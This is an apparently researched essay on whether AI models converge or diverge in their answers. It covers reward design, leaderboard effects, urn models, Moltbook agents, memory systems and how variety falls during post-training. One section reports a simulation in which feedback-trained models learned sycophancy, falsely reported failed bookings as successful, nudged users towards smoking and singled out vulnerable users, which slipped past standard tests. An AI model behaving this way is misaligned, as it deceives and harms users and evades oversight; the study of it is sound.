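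Both evasions replaced many possible attempts with one safe response. They came from gaps in Cursor's scoring and had little to do with users' tastes. Another company with the same gaps might get the same evasions, but one that had counted broken calls as failures from the start would have no reason to see the first. Such shortcuts can make a model repetitive without making it resemble its competitors.

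For an earlier Cursor model, saying nothing when unsure was the intended behaviour. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trained Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected reward of

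0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The best policy is therefore to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. If a programmer is equally likely to continue in any of five ways, each has a 20% chance of being right, so the model should not make a suggestion.

The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the suggestions that disappeared were ones they would have rejected. A reward like this narrows what the model offers but doesn't necessarily narrow the resulting code, because when several continuations are plausible, the programmer chooses one without a suggestion from the model.

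Companies also correct their mistakes, which limits how far a reward can push a model. Before Meta released version 12 of its character model, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's answers higher than the old one's in 70.7% of comparisons. Successful versions had win rates of 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new answers higher only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, regular use barely changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model too hard against an imperfect reward, and they then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

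Emoji use had jumped in versions 11 and 12. Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it, but the last version was still more than three times as likely as the first to include an emoji. Emoji use alone does not explain the failure well, because version 11 was one of the most successful releases.

Stock phrases needed a separate fix. "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown" each appeared at rates of 3% to 4%. Nie and colleagues found that the model tended to repeat undesirable patterns in its prompts, which included the earlier turns of logged conversations. A phrase that one version overused could therefore carry over to the next. A program that removed such phrases from the training data and prompts cut their frequency in live use by 60%.

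The effects of repeated updates compound only while a company keeps rewarding the same answers, and all three companies changed course once they noticed a problem. They noticed because the behaviour was irritating or because a measure of use fell. A gradual drift towards other companies' answers might not irritate anyone or reduce use, and none of the three companies reports having checked for it.

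### When companies reward different things

Approval, engagement and code that stays in place are different goals, and a field trial with a robot shows how much the choice of goal can matter. For *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) placed a 28-centimetre humanoid robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, where it gave directions and chatted with visitors in more than 1,400 encounters. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family generated what the robot said, and training did not change that model. The robot learned only which of six speech settings to use, each combining a speed (slow, normal or fast) with a level of detail (concise or detailed).

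The robot chose among the settings using Thompson sampling. For each setting, the program kept an estimate of the success rate and of how uncertain that estimate was. Before each encounter, it randomly drew a plausible success rate for every setting and used the setting with the highest draw. It therefore chose successful settings more often but still occasionally tried those with little data. Song and colleagues ran this procedure separately with three definitions of success, each for 467 to 480 encounters.

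| What counted as success | Setting used most | Setting with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor rated the encounter 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal speed, detailed (50.0% of encounters) | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) |
| The conversation ended with a farewell or thanks | Normal speed, concise (30.8%) | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) |
| The visitor and robot each spoke at least twice | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

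Song and colleagues conclude that which way of speaking works best depends on how success is defined. The clearest support comes from fast, detailed speech, which never led to a proper goodbye in eight attempts but was best at keeping people talking, succeeding 70 times out of 117.

The other differences are less certain. Concise speech at normal speed had the highest success rate under the first two definitions. Under the third it succeeded 55.6% of the time, about four percentage points behind the leaders, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few encounters. There was only one run per definition. Only one definition used ratings from users. For the other two, three of the researchers watched the encounters and voted on whether each was a success.

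Training on users' reactions can also push commercial models in opposite directions. Both of Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas Cursor's Composer learned to ask more questions because asking postponed a risky edit.

Companies that pursue the same goal may still learn different rewards. Nie and colleagues repeatedly retrained their model of annotators' preferences as new comparisons came in. On logged conversations, the version trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer in 72.5% of that month's comparisons, but in only 56% to 58% in the next three batches (guessing would get 50%). On live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 61% to between 50% and 51%.

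A reward model retrained on the December batch reached 74% on the logged conversations in it, so the later comparisons were not simply harder to judge. Nie and colleagues kept the annotation guidelines nearly constant and conclude that each batch captured relatively distinct preferences. If a reward model transfers this poorly from one autumn month to the next within a single company, two companies that collect reactions to their own models' answers may well disagree about which answer is best. Such a disagreement is enough to keep their models different when the KL penalty is weak.

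Some companies also plan to stop applying one reward or one set of habits to everyone. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It promised a choice of several default personalities and ways for users to influence their conversations with real-time feedback. Cursor is similarly interested in versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, since Jackson and colleagues expect coding patterns to differ between groups. Neither company estimates how much the resulting answers would differ. A choice of personalities, for instance, could change the tone of an answer without changing its ideas.

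### One model that treats users differently

Rewarding approval can also make a single model's answers vary more across users, because different people approve of different things. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in simulations five months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and let it talk to users simulated by other language models, who rated its answers. They trained the model on the answers rated especially good or bad, then repeated the process with new conversations.

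Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings tested. The model learned to agree strongly with users whose political questions revealed their opinions, however extreme. It learned to claim that failed flight bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the error and reacted badly to hearing about it. In the third setting, it nudged undecided users towards harmful actions such as taking up smoking, because the simulated users enjoyed the result and gave higher ratings afterwards.

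In the fourth setting, which resembled therapy, Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. One group rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes, such as a desire to use drugs, and the other rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still advising everyone else appropriately.

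The model could probably recognise these users more easily than it could in real life, because it read background information about each user. The researchers had instructed another model to write this information so that it implied these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The simulation therefore shows that training on approval can teach a model to treat people differently, but it gives little idea of how often training on real users' reactions would have this effect. The countermeasures were only partly effective. Adding safety examples to the training changed little, and using a judge model to filter out problematic conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

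Sycophancy complicates any comparison between companies. A sycophantic model gives opposite answers to two users with opposite political views, so its answers vary more across the public than those of a model that ignores the user's opinion. If every company trained its model this way, the models could all learn to agree with whoever is asking, and a given user would then get much the same answer from each of them. A test with neutral questions and no information about the user would miss both effects. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated their manipulative models no worse than the original.

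### A leaderboard as a shared reward

The argument for convergence is strongest when several companies pursue the same reward, and public leaderboards come closest to providing one. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and companies and the press follow the ranking closely. Developers who want a high rank therefore have to please the same pool of voters, whoever their own customers are.

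Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available weights received 29.7% between them. They also found that a few companies could test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

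A company can raise its score without changing any model by testing variants privately and picking the winner. If the scores of 27 equally good variants differed only through luck in the voting, the highest would on average be about two standard errors above their true level. If the variants differed in style, picking the winner would also move the company's entry towards the voters' taste without further training. The winning variant might not reach the public, because the site did not guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one people could use elsewhere.

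Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times, with samples from Chatbot Arena making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, slipped from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on Arena data had improved the model's answers to the site's questions without making it more knowledgeable.

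Part of the advantage came from familiarity with the prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues think companies probably use such data to improve their rank, but they don't document any company's training. GPT-4o was the judge in their experiment, so the win rates partly reflect its preferences.

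A higher win rate also doesn't show whether models have become more alike, because two models can each win half their contests against a third with completely different answers. Testing for convergence would require fine-tuning base models from several companies, each with different shares of the leaderboard's data. Researchers could then ask all of them the same open-ended questions and check whether answers from different companies' models become more similar as that share grows. Singh and colleagues varied the share in this way, but they used only one company's base model and scored only which answers won.

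## The argument that different experience makes AI systems different

Apart from shared leaderboards, an AI company learns mostly from its own customers. A company that sells a coding tool collects reactions to code, while one with a companion app collects reactions to small talk. Companies also define success differently, and the robot trial in the Japanese mall suggests that this choice alone can change which way of speaking is rated most successful.

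Companies also write different specifications for how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. When people or judge models score answers against these documents during training, the same answer can earn a high reward at one company and a low one at another. Even small differences in reward can matter, because with a weak KL penalty two models diverge if a different answer earns the highest reward for each.

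Systems could also become different even if they have the same users and goals, because early successes are partly luck and training reinforces them. Copies of a single model can diverge too, since each may store different memories.

### Early luck

A Pólya urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Here the colours stand for two equally good answers, and each added ball stands for an update that makes a model more likely to repeat the answer it has just given.

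The share of red in each urn settles down, since one more ball hardly changes an urn that already holds thousands. But it settles at a different level in each urn. The chance of drawing red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the other two orders with two reds have the same chance. In general, any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has the probability

k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

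and there are n! / [k! (n − k)!] such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n. After 99 draws, for example, an urn is exactly as likely to have produced no reds as 50 reds, with a 1% chance of each.

Across many such learners, red and blue remain equally common, so the pool of answers loses no variety and its entropy stays at 1 bit. Each learner becomes more repetitive, with the average entropy within a learner falling from 1 bit to about 0.72. The divergence between learners rises from 0 to about 0.28 bits.

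Luck matters less when learners start with firmer habits. If each urn starts with ten balls of each colour, about two-thirds settle between 39% and 61% red. If each starts with nine red balls and one blue, the average share of red stays at 90%, and only one urn in 512 ends up mostly blue. Similarly, in most of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with two equally rewarded numbers, the model settled on the number the base model already favoured. Chance may likewise do little to make laboratories' models differ if their base models are similar.

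The result changes if users clearly prefer one colour and only successes add a ball. Suppose users like red answers 60% of the time and blue answers 40% of the time. The number of red balls then grows at 1.5 times the percentage rate of blue balls, so it is roughly proportional to the number of blue balls raised to the power of 1.5. The share of red approaches 100% in every urn, whatever the first few draws were. How long this takes depends heavily on the size of the preference.

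| How often users like red and blue | Approximate draws until an urn is 99% red |
|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 200 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.6 million |
| 51% and 49% | 10⁵¹ |

These figures use average growth from one ball of each colour, and individual urns would vary. All learners soon agree when the preference is clear, but when it is very slight, the effects of early luck would last longer than any real system is in use.

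With a weak KL penalty, reinforcement learning acts on slight preferences much faster than an urn does. Luck then matters most where answers tie exactly or where a learner stops experimenting too soon. For example, a learner might try red and blue once each and from then on repeat whichever succeeded, tossing a coin if both or neither did. If red succeeds 60% of the time and blue 40%, two in five such learners end up repeating blue, the answer that users like less.

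### Pooled and separate learning

Suppose a company runs a thousand instances of one model. It could give each instance its own urn, and their habits would drift apart. Or it could have all of them draw from a single urn and add their new balls to it. Every instance would then have the same probabilities at any given time, so the divergence between them would be zero.

A shared set of weights works like the single urn. The company collects conversations from all its instances, calculates one change to the weights, and loads the result into every copy. A lesson from one user's conversations either reaches every copy or disappears in the average. If instances have separate memories or separate weights, the lesson stays with the instance that learned it.

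Pooling also reduces the role of luck. If a company makes 1,000 draws from the shared urn before adding the 1,000 new balls, most of the chance variation averages out. Across many such companies, the final shares of red would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, compared with 29 when each draw changes the urn immediately. Models that companies update on large batches of conversations are therefore less likely to drift apart by chance, although differences in the companies' users and goals can still separate them.

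A pooled model can still treat people differently if its input shows who they are, as Williams and colleagues' model did with its simulated therapy users. But the difference depends on the input, and two copies given the same input will have the same answer probabilities. Frequent pooled updates could therefore keep a company's instances alike while its model becomes less like other companies' models.

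### Competition between companies

Competition can push companies together or apart. In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling described two sellers on a street where customers prefer the nearer one. If both charge the same fixed price, each gains customers by moving towards the other, and they end up side by side in the middle.

The same can happen with film suggestions. In the earlier example, 45 people out of 100 like horror best, 40 like musicals best and 15 like comedy best. Comedy is everyone else's second choice. Suppose each laboratory's model always suggests one genre, and people use the model whose suggestion they like best. If two laboratories both suggest comedy, each gets 50 users. A laboratory that switched would get only 45 with horror or 40 with musicals. Neither has a reason to switch, so all 100 people get the same suggestion.

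With a third laboratory, none of the ten possible combinations of suggestions is stable, because in each of them at least one laboratory gains by switching. When all three suggest comedy, for example, each gets about 33 users, and one of them can get 45 by switching to horror. That leaves 27.5 users for each of the other two, and one of these can get 40 by switching to the musical. The laboratory still suggesting comedy then has only 15 users and would gain by switching to horror too, because horror is the comedy fans' second choice.

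Price competition gives companies another reason to differ. If two companies sell the same thing, customers choose the cheaper one, and the companies undercut each other until neither makes a profit. In a common version of Hotelling's model, the street is one unit long and a customer's inconvenience is t times the square of the distance to the seller. If the sellers stand a distance d apart, equally far from the middle, each can charge t × d more than its costs. That margin is zero when they stand side by side, and each seller does best by moving to its own end of the street.

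AI companies can also look for niches. Cursor, for example, is exploring versions for particular organisations. But a model made for a niche may still answer ordinary questions the way other models do. Customers compare prices, speed, coding ability and perhaps tone, but few would choose an assistant for its metaphors about time. So competition may do little to make models differ on open-ended questions, where mode collapse matters most.

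### Agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site similar to Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. People set up the agents with software such as OpenClaw, which reads an agent's personality, rules and memories from files. Experience on the site can therefore change an agent through the text in its files, even if its model's weights stay fixed. If different experience makes agents different, those on Moltbook should become less alike over time.

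An early study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), compared embeddings of posts from day to day and found little movement towards either diversity or similarity. The average embedding of each day's posts soon stopped changing, but individual posts remained far apart in meaning. The similarity between each post and its ten nearest neighbours from the same day rose for about three days and then levelled off. Old phrases kept disappearing as new ones appeared.

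For each agent with at least ten posts, Li and colleagues also compared the earlier half of its history with the later half. Agents were about as likely to move away from the site's overall average as towards it. The researchers concluded that Moltbook had a stable centre and a diverse periphery, with no sign that its agents were becoming progressively more alike.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, September 2026), a longer study, reached a less encouraging conclusion. It analysed 30,076 agents that posted regularly. For each agent and week, it calculated the average distance among the agent's own posts and comments, and the distance from these to the five nearest texts by other agents. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and two unrelated Reddit posts have one of about 0.89.

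Agents were much less varied than Reddit users on both measures. The average distance between an agent's own texts was 0.49, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user. The average distance to other authors' nearest texts was 0.32 for agents and 0.50 for Reddit users.

Each agent's writing also became less varied as the agent aged. Over an agent's first four weeks, the distance between its own texts fell by about 0.013 a week. Lai and colleagues also compared older and younger agents within the same calendar week, to rule out changes affecting the whole site, and found a fall of 0.010 a week. The distance to other agents fell by only 0.0024 a week, and by 0.0016 in the same-week comparison, where the margin of error just included zero. Reddit users showed no decline on either measure.

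The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they covered different periods and measured different things.

| | Li and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | At most the first 24 days (the paper is dated 19 February 2026) | 27 January to 15 June 2026 |
| Texts | Posts | Posts and comments |
| Variety over time | All posts on the site, day by day | Each agent's own texts, by the agent's age |
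| Change in individual agents | Movement of an agent's average position | Spread of an agent's texts and distance from others |
| Human comparison | None | Reddit users |

An agent's posts can become more alike while their average position stays the same. A site's posts can also stay equally varied overall while each agent's posts become more alike, if the agents settle on different subjects or new agents keep arriving. Li and colleagues had no human comparison, so they could show that posts were not becoming more alike, but not whether the posts were varied by human standards.

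The comparison with Reddit has its own limits. Lai and colleagues note that embedding distances also reflect topic, genre and length, so part of the gap may exist because agents write in fewer formats or about fewer subjects. Many agents also switched underlying models during the study.

Taken at face value, the figures support repetition more than divergence. If experience were pushing agents apart, the average distance between them should have grown, but it stayed level or fell slightly. The narrowing over four weeks, about 0.04, is small compared with the gap of 0.30 between agents and Reddit users. Most of the agents' lack of variety was therefore present before they had much experience of the site.

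### Configuration, feedback and human input

One reason agents changed so little may be that they ignored the reactions they got. Li and colleagues divided each agent's posts into successive blocks of about ten and, in each block, picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. They then checked whether the next block moved towards the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled within each block. The real and shuffled scores gave almost the same results. Commenting on a post also did not make an agent's later posts more like that post.

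How people configure an agent has a much more visible effect. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week. One had OpenClaw's default settings. Four others differed from it only in their personality file, four only in the underlying model, and four only in their operating rules and memory.

The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words among agents with different personality files, from 96 to 216 among agents with different models, and from 66 to 93 among agents with different rules and memory. Varying the personality file also produced the widest range in how often agents asked questions or disagreed. Some of this variation came from agents following explicit instructions, since the file for the agent that averaged nine words included an instruction to speak rarely. Wilson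 and colleagues also ran only one agent per setting, so they couldn't separate the effect of a setting from chance.

The effect of memory was less clear. Among agents with low autonomy, the one without memory took part in 11 communities and the one with memory in 4. Wilson and colleagues suggest that memory may create habits. But among agents with high autonomy, the one without memory took part in 5 communities and the one with memory in 8.

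The two studies suggest that an agent's configuration affects its behaviour more than social feedback does, but neither varied both configuration and feedback in the same agents. The evidence on feedback is also mixed, since *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found agents shifting towards content that earned upvotes. Upvotes don't automatically train an agent, so these results can't show how a model would respond if a company used such reactions as a reward in training.

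People may also be more involved than the site's premise implies. Brach and colleagues cite a finding that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often triggered the posts. Lai and colleagues studied what people contributed. About 13% of the agents they analysed ranked in the top fifth both for how varied their own texts were and for how different they were from other agents. They interviewed 11 owners, some with unusually novel agents and some with more typical ones, and surveyed 53 owners of agents that differed from their peers.

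Owners of the more varied agents cared more about originality. In the survey, 69% of them listed it among the qualities they judged their agent by, compared with 39% of owners whose agents were less varied than the typical agent. They didn't adjust their agents significantly more often, but they adjusted different things. In their most recent change, 39% had altered the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6% of the other owners. Stored context or memory was changed by 47% of the other owners, compared with 18% of those with more varied agents.

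From the interviews, it seems that broad experience made an agent's own texts more varied and unusual experience made an agent different from the others. Two owners gave their agents wide but familiar material, such as books, history and current events. Both agents ranked near the 99th percentile for the variety of their own texts, but only at the 55th and 59th for distance from other agents. The agents that stood out from others had more unusual material, including an invented religion, slug biology and an owner's volunteer work on food affordability.

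This is the best support from Moltbook for the idea that different experience produces different instances, but it is only an association. Lai and colleagues chose the interviewees by how novel their agents were, and owners may have written or edited some of the posts. The experience that mattered came mainly from deliberate human effort. An agent that gathers its experience from other agents might get much the same material as they do.

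### What memory does to answers

An assistant with a memory usually learns from one person. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the variety of the assistant's answers. Each test history combined a real conversation in which a user revealed a preference with unrelated conversations. The study then asked an open question in the same category as the preference but in a different setting. For example, if a user had preferred Python for one kind of cloud program, the study might ask for a programming language for another task where several languages would work.

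Six models answered each of the 1,000 questions ten times under each condition. A judge model grouped answers that were equivalent for the user's purposes, and Tan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the groups. The figures below are their results averaged over the six models.

| What the model received with the question | Average entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.19 |
| The whole history | 1.19 |
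| Past conversations retrieved by a simple search | 0.90 |
| Items from MemoryOS | 0.92 |
| Items from MemoryBank | 0.71 |
| Items from A-Mem | 0.70 |
| Items from mem0 | 0.61 |

The five memory methods reduced entropy by an average of 34.7% compared with giving the model the whole history. The effective number of answers fell from about 2.3 to 1.7. With a memory method, all ten answers were equivalent for about 34% of questions, compared with 6% when the model received only the question.

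Giving models the whole history, which contained the same preference, caused no average loss of variety, so the loss seems to arise when a memory system picks out the preference and presents it with little else. Longer histories weakened the effect. With A-Mem, the average number of distinct answers fell by 1.39 when the history contained only the conversation that revealed the preference, but by 0.54 when it also contained 100 others. Instructing the models to give diverse answers helped little, and raising the temperature above 1 did not close the gap.

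Memory can make each instance more repetitive while also making instances differ from one another. If users have different favourites among equally good answers, each instance concentrates on its own user's favourite, and the instances' combined answers can stay as varied as before. If users share a favourite, the combined answers become less varied too.

*MemBubble* measures only the variety within an instance. Each history comes with its own question, so the benchmark can't show whether two users' assistants answer the same question differently. A direct test would ask a model one question many times with different users' memories and calculate both parts of the entropy.

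### Learning each person's preferences

A company that wanted its model to suit different people could learn a separate reward for each of them. In the usual theory, which Kang analyses, user i's reward for answer a to question x is

Rᵢ(x, a) = λᵢ · φ(x, a)

Here φ(x, a) is a list of the answer's features, such as rigour or brevity, and λᵢ is the list of weights user i gives them. The learner estimates the features from all users' choices and the weights from each user's own choices. This combines pooled and separate learning, since the same features describe answers for all users, but users can rank those answers differently.

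Kang proves that this works efficiently only if users are diverse enough that their weights together cover every direction in which a change to the features could alter the best answer. When they do, a simple method that always acts on its current estimates keeps its total loss below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Without that diversity, the total loss of any method in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of time.

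Other methods personalise a system without changing the weights of its language model. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes a tutoring system that chooses between six prompts, each with its own teaching style. For every question, it shows a student two answers and records which one the student picks. It starts with a guess about each new student's preferences, based on previous students, and adjusts that guess during a session of 24 questions.

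On three groups of new students, the method removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from choosing prompts at random. The best fixed preferences for each student, worked out in hindsight, would have removed almost twice as much. The students were all simulated by a language model. But its choices matched those of two of the researchers about 74% of the time, slightly more often than the two researchers' choices matched each other.

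Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep each user's learning entirely separate in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*. FABLE, their system, places a small decision program around an unchanged language model. The program learns from one user's feedback when to consult memory, when to use tools or ask questions, and how to present the answer. In tests on agent tasks, FABLE matched simulated preferences about length better than the unmodified agent did, but its task completion rate did not clearly change.

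These methods could make assistants noticeably different to use, but mostly in style. Six teaching styles can produce six ways of explaining a proof, and a learned preference can shorten an answer, but the ideas still come from the same underlying model. Neither Puech and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues tested whether different users' systems gave different answers to an open-ended question.

### What researchers expect

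Forecasts differ widely on when AI systems will learn continually after release. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, listed continual learning among several problems that would take about a decade to solve. Two months later, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that it would probably be solved satisfactorily in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave 2032 as his median date for AI that learns a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

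An informal survey of AI safety researchers found similar disagreement. Five of the seven who answered thought there was a less than 50% chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most full-time jobs would learn this way. One respondent pointed out that developers would in effect have many models to guard against, because a single model would keep changing as it learned.

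How a model stores what it learns matters as much as when it learns it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects stored skills and long inputs to be enough for learning in deployment. He points out that anyone who trains individual lessons into a model's weights would have to repeat the work every few months, when a better model comes out, or stay one version behind. If he is right, most individual learning would remain in files, which can differ between users and carry over to a new model.

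The scenario *AI 2027* imagines a more centralised future, in which the leading company is updating its model's weights every day by early 2027. Later that year, people start to talk about the collective of instances instead of any particular one. Daily updates would let the model learn far more from use, but every instance would learn the same things.

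## The argument that models are alike before any user meets them

If different companies' models already give much the same answers at release, there is little left for shared rewards or separate experience to change. There is good reason to expect some likeness, because companies train their base models on overlapping copies of the web and fine-tune them on similar examples. Some of these examples were written by one another's models, and others come from the same public collections.

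*OLMo-Detect* (2026) documents one such overlap between OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, open models built on different base models. OLMo 2's developers drew their fine-tuning prompts from Tülu 3's data sources, and the mix for two of the OLMo 2 models contains 939,344 prompts. Such data can spread stock phrases as well as skills. The developers removed from a later mix any prompts that mention a date cutoff, because training on them had led a model to invent its own cutoff and to open answers with "As an AI language model".

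The argument claims that training removes most of a model's variety before release, and that the most common answers end up the same across different companies' models. Most experiments that follow a model through its training stages test only the first claim.

### Following models through training

Parikh (2026) tests both in *The One-Word Census*. Parikh gave 105 publicly available models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", asked for one-word replies, and pooled the answers. Parikh then used the pool to measure how unusual any other answer is. An answer's surprisal is −log₂ p bits, where p is the fraction of the pool that matches it. An answer that matches half the pool has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that matches an eighth of it has 3 bits.

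Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each training stage. Parikh ran every prompt 20 times on such checkpoints and calculated their average surprisal.

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.88 | 5.82 | 8.69 |
| After SFT | 2.44 | 3.74 | 5.62 |
| After DPO | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.75 |
| After RL | 2.15 | 3.26 | 5.92 |

OLMo 3.1 32B moved 3.73 bits towards the other models, and 3.44 of those bits came from SFT. Its answers also became less varied, with their entropy falling from 3.19 bits to 1.35 after SFT and 1.09 at the end. Tülu 3's later training stages moved it slightly away from the other models.

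However, the base models' scores are too high because Parikh had to sample them as raw text. A base model that reads "Name a tree" may add another instruction or start a story, and any word taken from that text will probably look like an unusual answer. Part of the drop at SFT therefore comes from the models learning to answer the prompt.

To separate the two effects, Parikh compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the pool's most common answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the pool's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% for a random ranking. For OLMo 3.1 32B, this figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the favourite's share of these answers' combined probability rose from 44% to 58%. In most categories, then, the model already favoured the pool's favourite before SFT, and SFT made it choose that answer more consistently.

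This is the best evidence that models favour the same answers before post-training. But the comparison is with a pool of finished models, many of which companies had already trained on human preferences. It shows that base models lean towards the answers these models give, but not how much preference training helped to make those answers so common.

### What fine-tuning brings out

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested whether fine-tuning can create a favourite answer or only bring out one the base model already has. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, which taught it the form "X is a Y". They asked it for 100 metaphors about each of five other topics. For four of the topics, one image was clearly the most common, such as a river for time, although none of these images had appeared in the 30 training metaphors.

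Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic. When it used the image the model already preferred, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers, compared with 1% to 12% when it used the sixth most common image. The model did not adopt food images, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

Fine-tuning can introduce a favourite as well as amplify one. Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify one, but the model in their study learned the implausible metaphor for time when the data contained five to seven copies of it. A phrase could easily occur that often in a commercial dataset with millions of examples.

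They also tried to bring out favourites without training. Three base models completed "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" with varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. The same models began to repeat images when the prompt started with "Sure! Happy to help." The table gives each model's most common image and how often it appeared.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
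| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

All three models had the same favourite image for doubt and for language, and their images for hope were closely related. Their favourites for nostalgia differed, and Llama's favourite for time was different from that of the other two. So base models can be very repetitive without all repeating the same images. The favourites also depended on the prompt. When Fortier and colleagues showed the models example metaphors about nature, images such as mist, seeds and fog became more common. A base model seems to have several possible favourites for a topic, and post-training may determine which one users see.

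*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports a related result for longer answers. When given examples and hints about content, base models wrote answers that resembled post-trained models' answers as closely as those resembled each other. This shows that base models can give such answers, but not that they would favour them without the hints.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied simpler choices, such as rolling a die or picking a random digit. They gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models 15 such tasks, started each reply with one of 100 phrases ranging from formal statements to jokes, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each phrase. In the base models, the phrase strongly affected the answers. One phrase might lead to many 7s and another to many 1s. After SFT, the distribution of answers was almost the same whatever the phrase.

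That distribution closely matched one that the base model had already produced for one of the phrases. Samanta and colleagues compare the base model's distribution to the seed from which a crystal grows. DPO and RL then concentrated the answers further on the numbers common in this seed distribution. Those numbers' share of the answers rose to about 1.43 times its base-model level in OLMo 2 and about 1.28 times in Tülu 3.

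The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers found each seed by searching the 100 base distributions for the one closest to the fine-tuned model's. They also found a seed in one family's base model that predicted the other family's answers after SFT, which is a stronger result. They describe the two training pipelines as independent and infer that the pattern comes from language data in general. But OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 share sources of fine-tuning prompts, which could also explain why they produce similar numbers.

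### Why studies disagree about the stage

The census suggests that SFT is the main step, but other studies find a larger role for DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows that the answer can depend on the training data. It compares three lines of models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base.

The Think models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models. The RL-Zero models are trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

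Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained on average.

| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

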